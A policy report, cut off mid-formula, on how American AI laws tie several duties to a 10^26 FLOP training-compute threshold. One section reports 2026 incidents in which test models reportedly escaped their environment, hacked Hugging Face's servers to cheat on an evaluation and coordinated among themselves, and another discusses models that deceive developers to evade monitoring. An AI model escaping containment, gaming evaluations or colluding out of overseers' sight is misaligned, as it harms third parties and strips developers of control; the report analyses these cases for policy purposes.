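# Risks of tying many AI rules to one shared threshold

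## What a regulatory threshold is and why AI laws use training compute

A regulatory threshold is a number at which a legal duty begins. For example, American banks with $250 billion or more in assets face closer supervision from the Federal Reserve than smaller banks do. Since 2023, several governments have set thresholds for artificial intelligence. Most of these are based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Lawmakers have often tied several duties to one threshold, which makes the rules easy to follow but means that a flaw in the threshold can undermine all of them.

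Grok-3, which the American company xAI released in February 2025, was the first language model in the research group Epoch AI's dataset with an estimated training compute above 10^26 FLOP, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. American officials and legislators have written four kinds of duty that start at that number. The first comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which in January 2025 required a licence to export the weights of such a model, unless the developer had published them. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever has them can run the model.) The other three duties come from SB 53, a California law of September 2025, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). A developer must report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. If it and its affiliates also took in more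 than $500 million in the previous year, it must publish and follow a plan for protecting unreleased weights from theft. It must also evaluate whether its models could contribute to a catastrophe, and publish summaries of the results.

The four duties never all applied to Grok-3 at once. The Commerce Department never enforced its licence rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026). SB 53 took effect only in January 2026. But none of the four duties, as written, would have covered the same model if training it had taken 9 × 10^25 operations.

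### How to count training compute

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, not the speed at which they are performed. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in a law journal, compares it to the distance a car has travelled. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed. At that rate, about 10,000 of these chips would take a year to reach 10^26 FLOP. In practice they would take longer, because chips rarely run at their rated speed.

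Developers do not have to add up chip-hours. For most language models a rule of thumb gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the pieces of words it reads during training. The formula multiplies by 6 because training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, about two to make a prediction and about four to work out how to correct it. A model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is over the American threshold. With 16 trillion tokens, it would need about 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP and stay under the threshold. Few people would expect the two models to differ much in ability.

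The formula covers only the main training run, known as pre-training. Lawmakers decide whether to count the later stages too, and they have not all made the same choice.

### Proxies, triggers and coupling

AI laws use training compute as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what a rule is meant to address, in this case danger. The threshold is the value of the proxy at which a duty begins. The trigger is the full legal test, which can include other conditions. For example, three triggers use the same compute threshold. In SB 53, crossing the threshold is enough to trigger incident reporting, but the security plan requirement also depends on the revenue test. The export rule applied only if a model crossed the same threshold, its weights were unpublished, and it was at least as powerful as the best model with published weights.

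Drift is a change over time in how well a fixed value of a proxy tracks risk. Better algorithms let developers reach a given ability with less compute, which is a reason to lower a compute threshold. There is also reason to raise the threshold if experience shows that models just above it do little harm.

Coupling means making several duties depend on the same trigger. If the threshold in that trigger becomes outdated, all of those duties are misapplied at the same time. Rules can also share only part of a trigger, so it helps to distinguish four degrees of coupling.

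Two rules can use the same proxy but set different thresholds. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 both use training compute, but the EU threshold for models with "systemic risk" is 10^25 FLOP, while California's is 10^26. Anything that makes compute a worse guide to danger weakens both laws. However, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP falls under only the EU law, and each legislature can change its own threshold independently.

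SB 53 and the export rule also used the same threshold, 10^26 operations. Developers who stopped at 9.9 × 10^25 would have avoided both rules, so they had more reason to stop there than either rule alone would have given them. The two rules were still worded separately. The export rule exempted models with published weights, and SB 53 does not. If a court had read one rule narrowly, the other would not have changed.

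The duties within SB 53 are tied together more closely, because the safety plan, the transparency report and the incident reports all rely on a single statutory definition of "frontier model". If the legislature amends that definition, all three duties change. Each duty can still carry extra conditions, such as the revenue test. Two agencies applying the same definition can also reach different totals for the same model if the definition leaves open how to count training compute.

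The last thing rules can share is the counting method, the list of operations included in the total. SB 53 counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications in addition to the original training run. The Bureau of Industry and Security also counted later training but left out the collection and curation of data. A recital in the European law includes the generation of synthetic data, which a model produces for use in training. A developer who uses a lot of compute to generate synthetic data could therefore be above the threshold under one law and below it under another, even if both laws set the same number. A shared method removes that difference, but it also means that a single accounting decision can lower a model's total under every law that uses the method. Laws that share a method can still impose different duties and set different thresholds, even a factor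 of ten apart.

How training compute is counted mattered less in 2024 than it does now. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1 per cent to the total. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning has since taken on a larger role, and uses pre-training compute as its example of how a proxy can go wrong.

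### Why lawmakers chose compute

The choice of training compute rests on a series of correlations. Researchers have found that a model's error in predicting text falls predictably as its training compute increases, a pattern described by scaling laws. Models with lower error tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more damage when people misuse them or when they fail. Heim and Koessler make this argument but acknowledge that these correlations are all imperfect, which makes compute "a very crude proxy for risk". They still favour using it, mostly for practical reasons.

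Timing is one reason AI laws use training compute. A developer can work out the compute of a training run before it starts, and has to do so anyway to budget for it. Test results exist only once there is a model to test, and the number of users is known only after release. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of academics prepared at the request of Governor Gavin Newsom, points out that it is hard to hold a developer to rules about its training data if it learns only after deployment that the rules apply.

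Compute is also easy to measure, because it is a single number that developers can calculate from figures they already have. No comparable number exists for how dangerous a model is. A law that used test scores would have to specify which tests to use, and people who know what a test contains can tune a model to score well on it.

Outsiders can also check the figure, at least in principle. Companies that rent out chips know how many a customer used and for how long, and they can confirm this without seeing the model's design or data. Verification depends on someone having the right to see these records, because checking is much harder without them. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus was trained with 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, but it inferred this from benchmark scores and marks the estimate as low-precision. If the true figure were half that, the model would fall below the European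 threshold.

Finally, a compute threshold spares small developers from the rules. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a final training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 operations and $70 million at 10^26, excluding staff and earlier experiments. Few startups or universities could spend that much. But the computing power that a dollar buys in machine-learning chips had been doubling about every two years, so smaller firms can gradually afford training runs above a fixed threshold.

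California wrote several of these considerations into SB 53. State officials review the law's definitions each year and must aim for tests that are simple, that developers can apply early, and that others can verify. Compute meets those aims better than most alternatives, and would do so even if it became a weaker indicator of risk.

### Compute as a first filter, and the objections of 2024

Because training compute is a crude proxy for risk, Heim and Koessler argued that crossing a compute threshold should trigger duties that are inexpensive and easy to reverse, while costly or irreversible duties should wait for better evidence. Compute would serve as a first filter: developers of models above the threshold would have to notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks, and the results would determine which safeguards it needs. Some precautions, such as securing the weights, could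 start at the threshold, provided the developer could relax them if the model turned out to be safe. Heim and Koessler thought that most AI rules, including those on discrimination, copyright and privacy, should not depend on compute at all.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay from autumn 2024, defended the same two-stage design. It argued that if regulators dropped the compute threshold and judged models only by their dangerous abilities, somebody would have to test every new model for those abilities. Many startups could not afford the testing, though large companies could, and most of the tests would be on models that nobody had reason to fear.

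The argument is persuasive for notification and testing. It gives much less support to the American export rule, under which crossing 10^26 led, for most destinations, straight to a presumption that the government would refuse a licence. A filter also corrects only one kind of mistake, since tests can clear a harmless model above the threshold but a dangerous model below it is never sent for testing. The European law partly makes up for this by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold, but SB 53's definition of a frontier model includes no alternative to the threshold.

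The main objections that year came from Cohere, a company that develops language models, and from Sara Hooker, who led its research arm. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) contrasted compute with the measures behind doctors' limits for low birth weight and aviation authorities' limits for obstacles near airports, which have a direct and well-documented link to harm. The company argued that compute lacks such a link for two reasons. Capability also depends on the quality of the data, the design of the model and the tuning after training. Risk depends on more than capability, including what the training data contained and where people use the model. Cohere added that there was no agreed way to count operations, and warned that developers might game the threshold instead of dealing with the risks.

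Cohere's most striking evidence was a set of small models that outperformed larger ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, beat Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. This is good evidence against judging models by size, but weaker evidence against judging them by compute. Compute also depends on the amount of training data, and a small model may have been trained on far more text. The results are also compatible with Heim and Koessler's claim that a developer who keeps the same design and training method cannot cut compute without losing capability, because Cohere compared models with different designs and methods. If both are right, a compute threshold may be hard to evade in any given year and still go out of date within a few years.

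Both sides also wanted regulators to update their thresholds and use other measures alongside compute. Later work has mostly taken a similar position, though the dispute continues. The California report concluded that compute should not be used alone and may work best as an initial screen. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) still found no consensus among researchers. Some accept compute thresholds if governments design them well, some accept them only in combination with measures that track risk more closely, and others reject them. By September 2026, *Beyond Training* (2026) was describing compute thresholds as a useful pre-screen that does not govern what happens after training.

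### The case for a common line

There are good reasons for several duties to share one threshold, even though training compute is a rough proxy and separate thresholds might seem safer. A developer facing five laws with five definitions has to get legal advice on each and keep five tallies of the same training run. With one definition, it needs advice on only one test and keeps one tally. An auditor who has checked that tally for one agency has in effect checked it for the others. This matters most to firms with few lawyers, which are the ones that thresholds are supposed to spare.

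Policymakers and researchers have sought to make AI rules consistent across jurisdictions. The California report urged the state to harmonize with rules elsewhere so that companies would not have to do the same work twice. SB 53 requires officials to align the state's definitions with any federal definition adopted later that is consistent with the law's purposes. The state may also let a developer meet its incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule, which works smoothly only if both rules cover the same models. Heim and Koessler wanted European and American lawmakers to use the same word for what they were counting, so that regulators could cooperate. When Newsom signed SB 53, he described it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

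A shared threshold also prevents gaps between rules, which often depend on one another. If developers had to report incidents starting at 10^26 FLOP but had to secure model weights only from 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the developer of a model in between might have to report harm from a theft that no rule had required it to guard against.

Some of these benefits require more coupling than others. A single audit needs only a common counting method, because agencies can apply different thresholds to the same count. Closing the gaps requires a common threshold, which leaves a model just below it outside every regime.

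## How the 10^26 line spread through American law

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 brought 10^26 operations into American law in October 2023 as a temporary threshold. The order required developers of powerful models to report to the Commerce Department on their training plans, how they protected their model weights, and their safety test results (Federal Register, 2023). The Secretary of Commerce had to define which models this covered and update the definition regularly. Until the Secretary issued the first definition, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

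President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, a month before Grok-3 came out. The 10^26 threshold originally covered the next generation of models but not those already on sale.

The order also used 10^26 in a rule that would have required cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained models with potential for malicious hacking. This rule applied only if the training also took place in a single data centre with a capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. The Secretary could change these conditions too. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the order set a separate reporting threshold of 10^23, a thousand times lower. California's later bills adopted the 10^26 threshold but not the 10^23 one.

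### SB 1047 and its cost test

State Senator Scott Wiener used the same number in SB 1047, a February 2024 California bill that would have required much more than reports (AGORA, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024). Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, build a way to shut it down completely and write a safety protocol. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause mass casualties or comparable harm, and could not have released it if the risk was unreasonable. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and developers would have had 72 hours to report safety incidents.

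SB 1047 added a cost test, covering a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. At first the two tests would have picked out nearly the same models. Harned, in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, cites an estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that training a model with 10^26 operations would cost $70 million to $100 million. But if computing kept getting cheaper at its recent rate, $100 million would buy four times as much after four years, and a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations could by then cost too little for the bill to cover.

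The cost test also meant that, in practice, California could have raised an outdated compute threshold but could hardly have lowered it. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency could have replaced 10^26 with another number, but the bill fixed the $100 million figure, apart from adjustments for inflation. If the agency had cut the compute threshold to 3 × 10^25 because smaller models had become dangerous, the bill would still not have covered a model of that size, which would have cost roughly $20 million to $30 million at 2024 prices.

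Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), he agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe but objected to a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He added that rules for AI must keep pace with the technology.

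### The export rule and the security of weights

The Commerce Department used 10^26 again in the export rule of January 2025. The rule protected model weights mainly by limiting where they could go, but it also allowed some exports without a separate licence for each one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* mentions new licence exceptions and a revised scheme for approving data centres. The rule came with security requirements for storing advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

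The export rule did not set a general security standard for AI developers. A company that kept its weights on servers in the United States was not exporting them, so the rule did not tell it how to guard them. The executive order required developers to report their security measures, and SB 1047 would have required them to adopt reasonable protections before training began. All three measures dealt with the theft or spread of weights and used the same compute threshold, but their requirements differed widely.

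The Bureau could change the number in the export rule by issuing a new regulation. It never had to, because in May 2025 it announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it.

### How California narrowed SB 53

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53. The version that the Assembly's privacy committee considered in July applied to "large developers", meaning anyone who had trained at least one model with more than 10^26 operations. A large developer's duties also covered its other general-purpose models, although it could explain in its safety protocol why some of them posed no serious risk. The committee proposed adding a revenue test of $100 million to spare smaller startups.

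The July version also let the state attorney general redefine "large developer" by regulation from 2027, as long as the definition stayed focused on well-resourced developers at the frontier of AI. If the attorney general concluded that smaller developers, or those well behind the frontier, could also cause a catastrophe, he could only propose a remedy to the legislature. Still, he could have replaced the compute threshold with something better without waiting for a new law.

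By September, the bill was considerably weaker. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), attributes the changes to an effort to address opponents' concerns. The bill no longer covered models below the compute threshold, even if their developer had crossed it with another model. If a company had trained one model with 2 × 10^26 operations and another with 5 × 10^25, the July version could cover both, but the September version covered only the larger one. Developers can choose whether to report incidents involving the smaller model.

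Legislators also took away the attorney general's power to change the definition. The California Department of Technology must review the definitions and send recommendations to the legislature by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. Only the legislature can act on them, so a regulator who noticed that 10^26 no longer tracked danger could only recommend a change.

Other changes reduced what the law demands of the developers it covers. Lawmakers raised the revenue test to $500 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030. They also narrowed the definition of a critical safety incident. In July it included any unauthorized access to a model's weights, but by September the access had to result in death or injury, so stealing the weights would not by itself meet that part of the definition.

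Developers below the revenue threshold must still report incidents and publish a basic transparency report. SB 53 thus has two tiers, but both begin at 10^26, so a developer with no model above that line has none of these duties, even if it has billions in revenue.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act originally used compute spending as its second test. An early State Senate version applied to developers that had trained a frontier model costing more than $5 million in compute and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. It exempted accredited universities doing academic research. The trade publication The Paypers reported in November 2026 that the version taking effect in January 2027 instead requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours.

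A spending test and a revenue test cover different companies. A startup that has spent $150 million on training but has no customers yet would meet the earlier spending test but not the revenue test. Revenue is a reasonable measure of whether a company can afford to comply, but a worse measure of whether it has built something dangerous.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which also takes effect in 2027. It was the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to a July 2026 note by the law firm Morrison Foerster. California had considered the same requirement but dropped it.

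The table compares the state laws with the federal measures and with the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026. "Large" and "very large" refer to the size of the developer.

| Measure | Export | Security of weights | Reporting | Evaluation or audit | Second test | Who can change the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked January 2025) | None | Report protections | Training plans; foreign cloud customers | Report test results | Data centre capacity, for the cloud duty only | Commerce Department |
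| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | None | Protect weights before training | Incidents within 72 hours | Testing before release; annual audit | Training cost above $100 million | State agency, from 2027 |
| Export rule (2025, never enforced) | Licence | Limits on where weights can go | None | None | Weights unpublished; model at least as powerful as the best published one | Bureau of Industry and Security |
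| SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | None | Published plan (large) | Incidents within 15 days | Risk assessments (large) | Revenue above $500 million, for large developers' duties | Legislature, with yearly advice |
| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | None | Safety framework | Incidents within 72 hours | Safety framework | Revenue above $500 million | Legislature |
| SB 315 (from January 2027) | None | Safety framework | Incidents | Annual audit from 2028 | Large developers, for audits | Legislature |
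| FRONTIER Act (bill, July 2026 text) | None | Published plan (large) | Incidents | Annual audit (large); licensed verifier (very large) | Revenue and AI spending, by tier | Commerce Department, upwards only |

### Whether the duties ever applied together

Export, security and reporting duties were all tied to 10^26 on paper for most of 2026, from the start of SB 53 until the formal withdrawal of the export rule, but they never bound developers at the same time. The export rule took effect on January 13, 2025, a week before Trump revoked the executive order, so both the rule and the federal reporting duty were law for that week. But companies did not have to comply with the export rule until May 15, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025), and by then the Bureau had decided not to enforce it.

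California has used the 10^26 line for both security and reporting duties since January 2026, at least for developers above the revenue threshold. Several duties could therefore fail together, but so far this risk exists mainly within single laws. It will grow in January 2027, when developers will face three state laws with closely related definitions.

### The federal bills

Congress may replace those state laws with a single federal one. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and imposed duties on large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). *Unpacking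 the Great American AI Act* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, concluded that the freeze could override all three state frontier laws.

Obernolte and Trahan turned the part on frontier models into a separate bill in July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill kept the compute threshold of 10^26 and California's way of counting, but it replaced the single revenue test with tiers based on both revenue and spending over the previous three years:

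- Every developer of a model above 10^26 must publish a transparency report and report critical incidents.
- A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, must also publish a safety framework and pay for an annual audit.
- A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, must also hire a licensed outside organization to assess its safety measures continuously.

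The spending test covers companies that SB 53 treats as small. A developer with $100 million in annual revenue and $2 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a safety framework under the FRONTIER Act but not under SB 53. The tiers also make the jump in cost at any one threshold smaller, because a developer takes on the most expensive duties only as it grows. But they don't address dangerous models below 10^26, because a developer's revenue and spending matter only after it crosses that line.

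A more serious problem is that the bill would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the threshold but not lower it. The Under Secretary would review the numbers at least every two years and set them at the level that best captures the models and developers that pose a catastrophic risk. This would require considering advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower the threshold.

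Under current state laws, California or New York could lower its own threshold if 10^26 turned out to be too high. The FRONTIER Act would largely prevent this. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), states could not impose new duties on AI developers concerning catastrophic risk transparency, independent audits or incident reporting. The clause specifically targets SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Congress would then have to pass another law to correct the threshold.

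The threshold would also limit the government's emergency powers. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or use of a frontier model after finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. As written, the bill would not let the Secretary use this power against a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, however strong the evidence. The threshold seems unnecessary here, because the Secretary would already have examined the model and found it dangerous before using the power.

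The bill was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor of the bill, had pushed for the committee to take it up that month and wanted to add language on containing models. The sponsors updated the bill in November, so the figures in the July text may be out of date.

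### What legislators gained by copying the number

The wording of these measures suggests that legislators mostly copied the number. The executive order, SB 1047, SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act all refer to "a quantity of computing power greater than" 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". SB 1047 also borrowed the order's technical description of a computing cluster, but Harned points out that it dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single data centre.

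None of the four texts explains why the number should be 10^26 and not, say, 3 × 10^25. SB 1047's opening findings warn about weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, but they do not connect those dangers to any amount of compute. Legislators did revise the second test, from training cost to revenue and then to a mixture of revenue and spending, but mostly to decide which companies should bear the burden. The Commerce Department did more to adapt the number for its export rule, by exempting models weaker than the best published one.

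Copying had practical advantages. Developers who had prepared to report under the executive order already knew how to check whether they were above the line. Legislators could avoid a technical argument that few of them were equipped to settle and concentrate on what developers should have to do. The July version of California's SB 53 encouraged copying, since it would have required the attorney general to consider similar thresholds in federal law and international standards before changing the state's definition.

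The state laws also attach mostly light duties to the number, which suits a crude proxy, as Heim and Koessler argued. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports the three state laws' focus on transparency because the technology changes too quickly for detailed rules. The FRONTIER Act attaches the same number to the power to halt a model's development, and the light duties in the state laws do not justify that.

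The main loss in copying the 10^26 threshold was the ability to revise it easily. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes a common arrangement in which Congress sets a basic definition and an agency fills in and updates the technical details. Executive Order 14110 gave the Commerce Department similar flexibility and treated 10^26 as a placeholder until officials found something better. California wrote the number into law, so changing it requires a vote of the legislature. It did this eight months after the order was revoked, when Grok-3 had already reached the threshold.

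## Capable models below the 10^26 line in 2026

In July 2026, about seven months after SB 53 took effect, two models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment, reached the internet and got into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share models and datasets. OpenAI itself disclosed the attack and called it "an unprecedented cyber incident", according to Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing*. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the models apparently sought information that would let them cheat on an internal evaluation. OpenAI staff later said that the models had worked together through message boards, with no people involved.

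SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this. Politico reported that the attack fell outside California's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, and those did not trigger the law either. The state also said the OpenAI attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

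Developers that SB 53 doesn't cover still have obligations under other laws, so the state can still act against them. In November, California sued OpenAI over the attack. The state says OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing and missed warnings beforehand, according to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026).

### Compute or harm

SB 53 requires a report only if an incident involves a model trained with more than 10^26 operations and counts as a "critical safety incident", so "reporting threshold" could refer to either test. If the models were below the compute line, the law's other duties for such models did not apply either. If the harm was too small, only the reporting duty did not apply, and a lower compute line would not have made the incident reportable.

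The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three of them require actual harm: death or injury from tampering with a model's weights, death or injury from a loss of control over the model, or damage from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. No harm reported from the Hugging Face attack is near that scale.

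The remaining kind does not require injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Behaviour during an evaluation designed to provoke such deception does not count. The attack probably does not fit, although a lawyer could argue that it does because the models escaped OpenAI's controls while pursuing a goal of their own. Hacking another company is not the same as deceiving the developer, and the state would also have had to show the higher risk. The definition of harm would therefore probably have excluded the attack even if both models had been far above 10^26.

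The companies involved have identified different problems. In August OpenAI asked California to make developers monitor frontier models during training and evaluation, and to cover conduct that could break through another company's security and expose its confidential information. This would change which stages of development and types of harm the law covers, but a model below 10^26 would still be outside it unless legislators also changed the definition of "frontier model". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, instead blamed the compute line in December, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. He also acknowledged that Anthropic cannot see how much compute its competitors use, which makes his explanation hard to verify for OpenAI's models.

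California officially responded on November 18 with *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report its Government Operations Agency wrote with advice from four outside experts. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists the report's main recommendations, under which the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, expand incident reporting, and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown. Standards for every company would close a gap left by the compute line, and wider incident reporting would close one left by the definition of harm, so the recommendations fit either explanation of why SB 53 missed the attack.

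Pho reported Scott Wiener's view that Governor Newsom was wrong to veto SB 1047 and sign the narrower SB 53. That complaint is fair if the definition of harm was the obstacle. But SB 1047 used the same 10^26 line and added a cost test, so models too small for SB 53 would also have been too small for SB 1047.

None of the November recommendations has legal force yet. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

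### What Anthropic disclosed in December

On December 4, 2026, McCandlish, who oversees safety as Anthropic scales up its models, said the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 operations. He said some of these models had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, and some had used considerably less compute than the threshold. He also said that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses, and that a regulator relying only on 10^26 could miss capable models.

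The legislature wanted the term "frontier model" to cover models at the frontier of AI development. If McCandlish is right, some models at the frontier in 2026 did not meet the definition, which is a more serious problem for SB 53 than one unreported incident.

However, McCandlish did not give a total for any individual model, and "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to be above the line. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, the commenter Vladimir Nesov guessed from prices and hardware, not from Anthropic's records, that several Claude Opus models fell below 10^26 while the larger Mythos and Fable models used more. If so, the line still covers Anthropic's most powerful models but misses the next tier down.

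McCandlish also did not publish a full counting method. According to backslashN, he later clarified that the figure includes post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pre-training. That removes the most obvious way the figure could mislead, but it is still unclear whether Anthropic counted the compute for generating training data or for any larger model that a smaller one learned from.

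Even the word "operation" is open to interpretation. Chips can calculate with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which is less precise but usually about twice as fast. SB 53 refers to "integer or floating-point operations" without mentioning precision, so an 8-bit operation presumably counts as much as a 16-bit one. A developer who performed 1.6 × 10^26 operations in 8-bit arithmetic would be above the line, but halving the number to get a 16-bit equivalent would give 8 × 10^25, which is below it. There is no sign that Anthropic converted its figure this way, but readers cannot rule it out without knowing how the figure was calculated.

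The disclosure has some credibility because it was awkward for Anthropic. AI companies usually keep training compute secret from competitors, and McCandlish admitted that publishing it had a downside. He also used the disclosure to argue for a lower threshold that would bring more of Anthropic's own models under regulation.

### Which duties lapse

Most of SB 53's duties apply only to frontier models, those above the 10^26 line, so a model below it is exempt from all of these duties, even if its developer has another model above the line. A large developer's safety framework, including its cybersecurity measures for protecting model weights, has to cover only frontier models. Transparency reports are due only when a developer releases a frontier model or substantially changes one. Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of risks from internal use, every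 three months or on another reasonable schedule, but these too have to cover only frontier models. Incident reports and the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk have the same limit.

The whistleblower protections in the California Legislature's bill depend on the developer instead of the model's compute. They are in a separate part of the bill that defines catastrophic risk in terms of any general-purpose model, with no compute minimum. An employee responsible for managing serious incidents can therefore report a danger from a smaller model, and the developer may not retaliate. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns.

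This protection applies only once a developer has crossed 10^26 or started a training run intended to cross it. After that, it also covers the developer's smaller models. Employees of a company that has always stayed below the line have no protection under this part of the law.

For most of the models McCandlish described, California could not require an incident report. It could rely on Anthropic's employees to raise concerns, but only if Anthropic had trained at least one larger model. Whistleblowers are a useful backup because they can raise concerns about a model regardless of its training compute. They are no substitute for routine reporting, because someone has to notice a problem and be willing to complain about it.

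### How capable models fall below a fixed line

Better algorithms are the simplest cause of drift, and McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to them. He expects improvements to come faster as AI systems do more of the research, even if training runs do not grow much.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and is rewarded for good answers, changes how much ability each training operation adds. In an essay, Epoch AI and members of Google DeepMind's policy team compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI had probably built from GPT-4o by adding training in step-by-step reasoning. Scores rose from 48 to 77 per cent on a test of graduate-level science questions and from 50 to 95 per cent on hard mathematics problems. The extra training probably took less than 10 per cent of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o.

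Suppose a developer pre-trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then added 10 per cent more through reinforcement learning. The total would be 9.9 × 10^25, just below California's line. SB 53 counts the reinforcement learning, but it gives those operations the same weight as all the others, although they may have added far more ability. Part of o1's improvement also came from letting the model use more computation when it answered, which needs no further training.

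Distillation, by contrast, moves compute out of the total. A developer trains a large "teacher" model and then trains a smaller "student" to imitate its outputs. The student can learn more from each operation than it would from text alone. Epoch AI noted that an early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with about 3 per cent of the training compute. These models were tiny by today's standards, and the ratio may not hold for large ones. But Meta used distillation for its Llama 4 models, and the method has become common among leading developers.

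Under SB 53's counting rule, a student model distilled from a larger teacher model is arguably a new model with its own training run, in which case the teacher's compute does not count towards it. On that reading, SB 53 would cover a teacher trained with 3 × 10^26 operations but not a student trained with 3 × 10^25, even if the student had acquired most of the teacher's dangerous abilities.

Synthetic data can hide compute in a similar way. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating text with another model took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training. Epoch AI calls this an extreme case, but developers now use models to filter data and to build practice environments for reinforcement learning. They also train separate "reward models" to score a model's answers, which can take a lot of compute that regulators do not count.

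Finally, a model can become more capable after training ends. A coding model that can run programs, search the web and keep notes can do much more than the same model answering questions in a chat window. Anthropic's Claude Code gives a Claude model such tools without further training, so even a complete count of training compute would not reflect the added capability.

These causes need different remedies. Legislators can respond to better algorithms by lowering the threshold, and to distillation or synthetic data by changing what developers have to count. Neither change would deal with tools. Epoch AI similarly argued that regularly updating a threshold would be enough only if pre-training algorithms were the only thing improving. It still considered compute a useful first filter, since the strongest abilities would probably keep appearing where developers used the most compute. Anthropic's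 disclosure weakens that argument but does not refute it, because the company's strongest models may well have been above the line.

### How long a fixed line lasts

The effect of better algorithms is easy to put into a formula. If it takes C0 operations to train a model with a certain ability today, and improvements divide that amount by g every year, then after t years it takes
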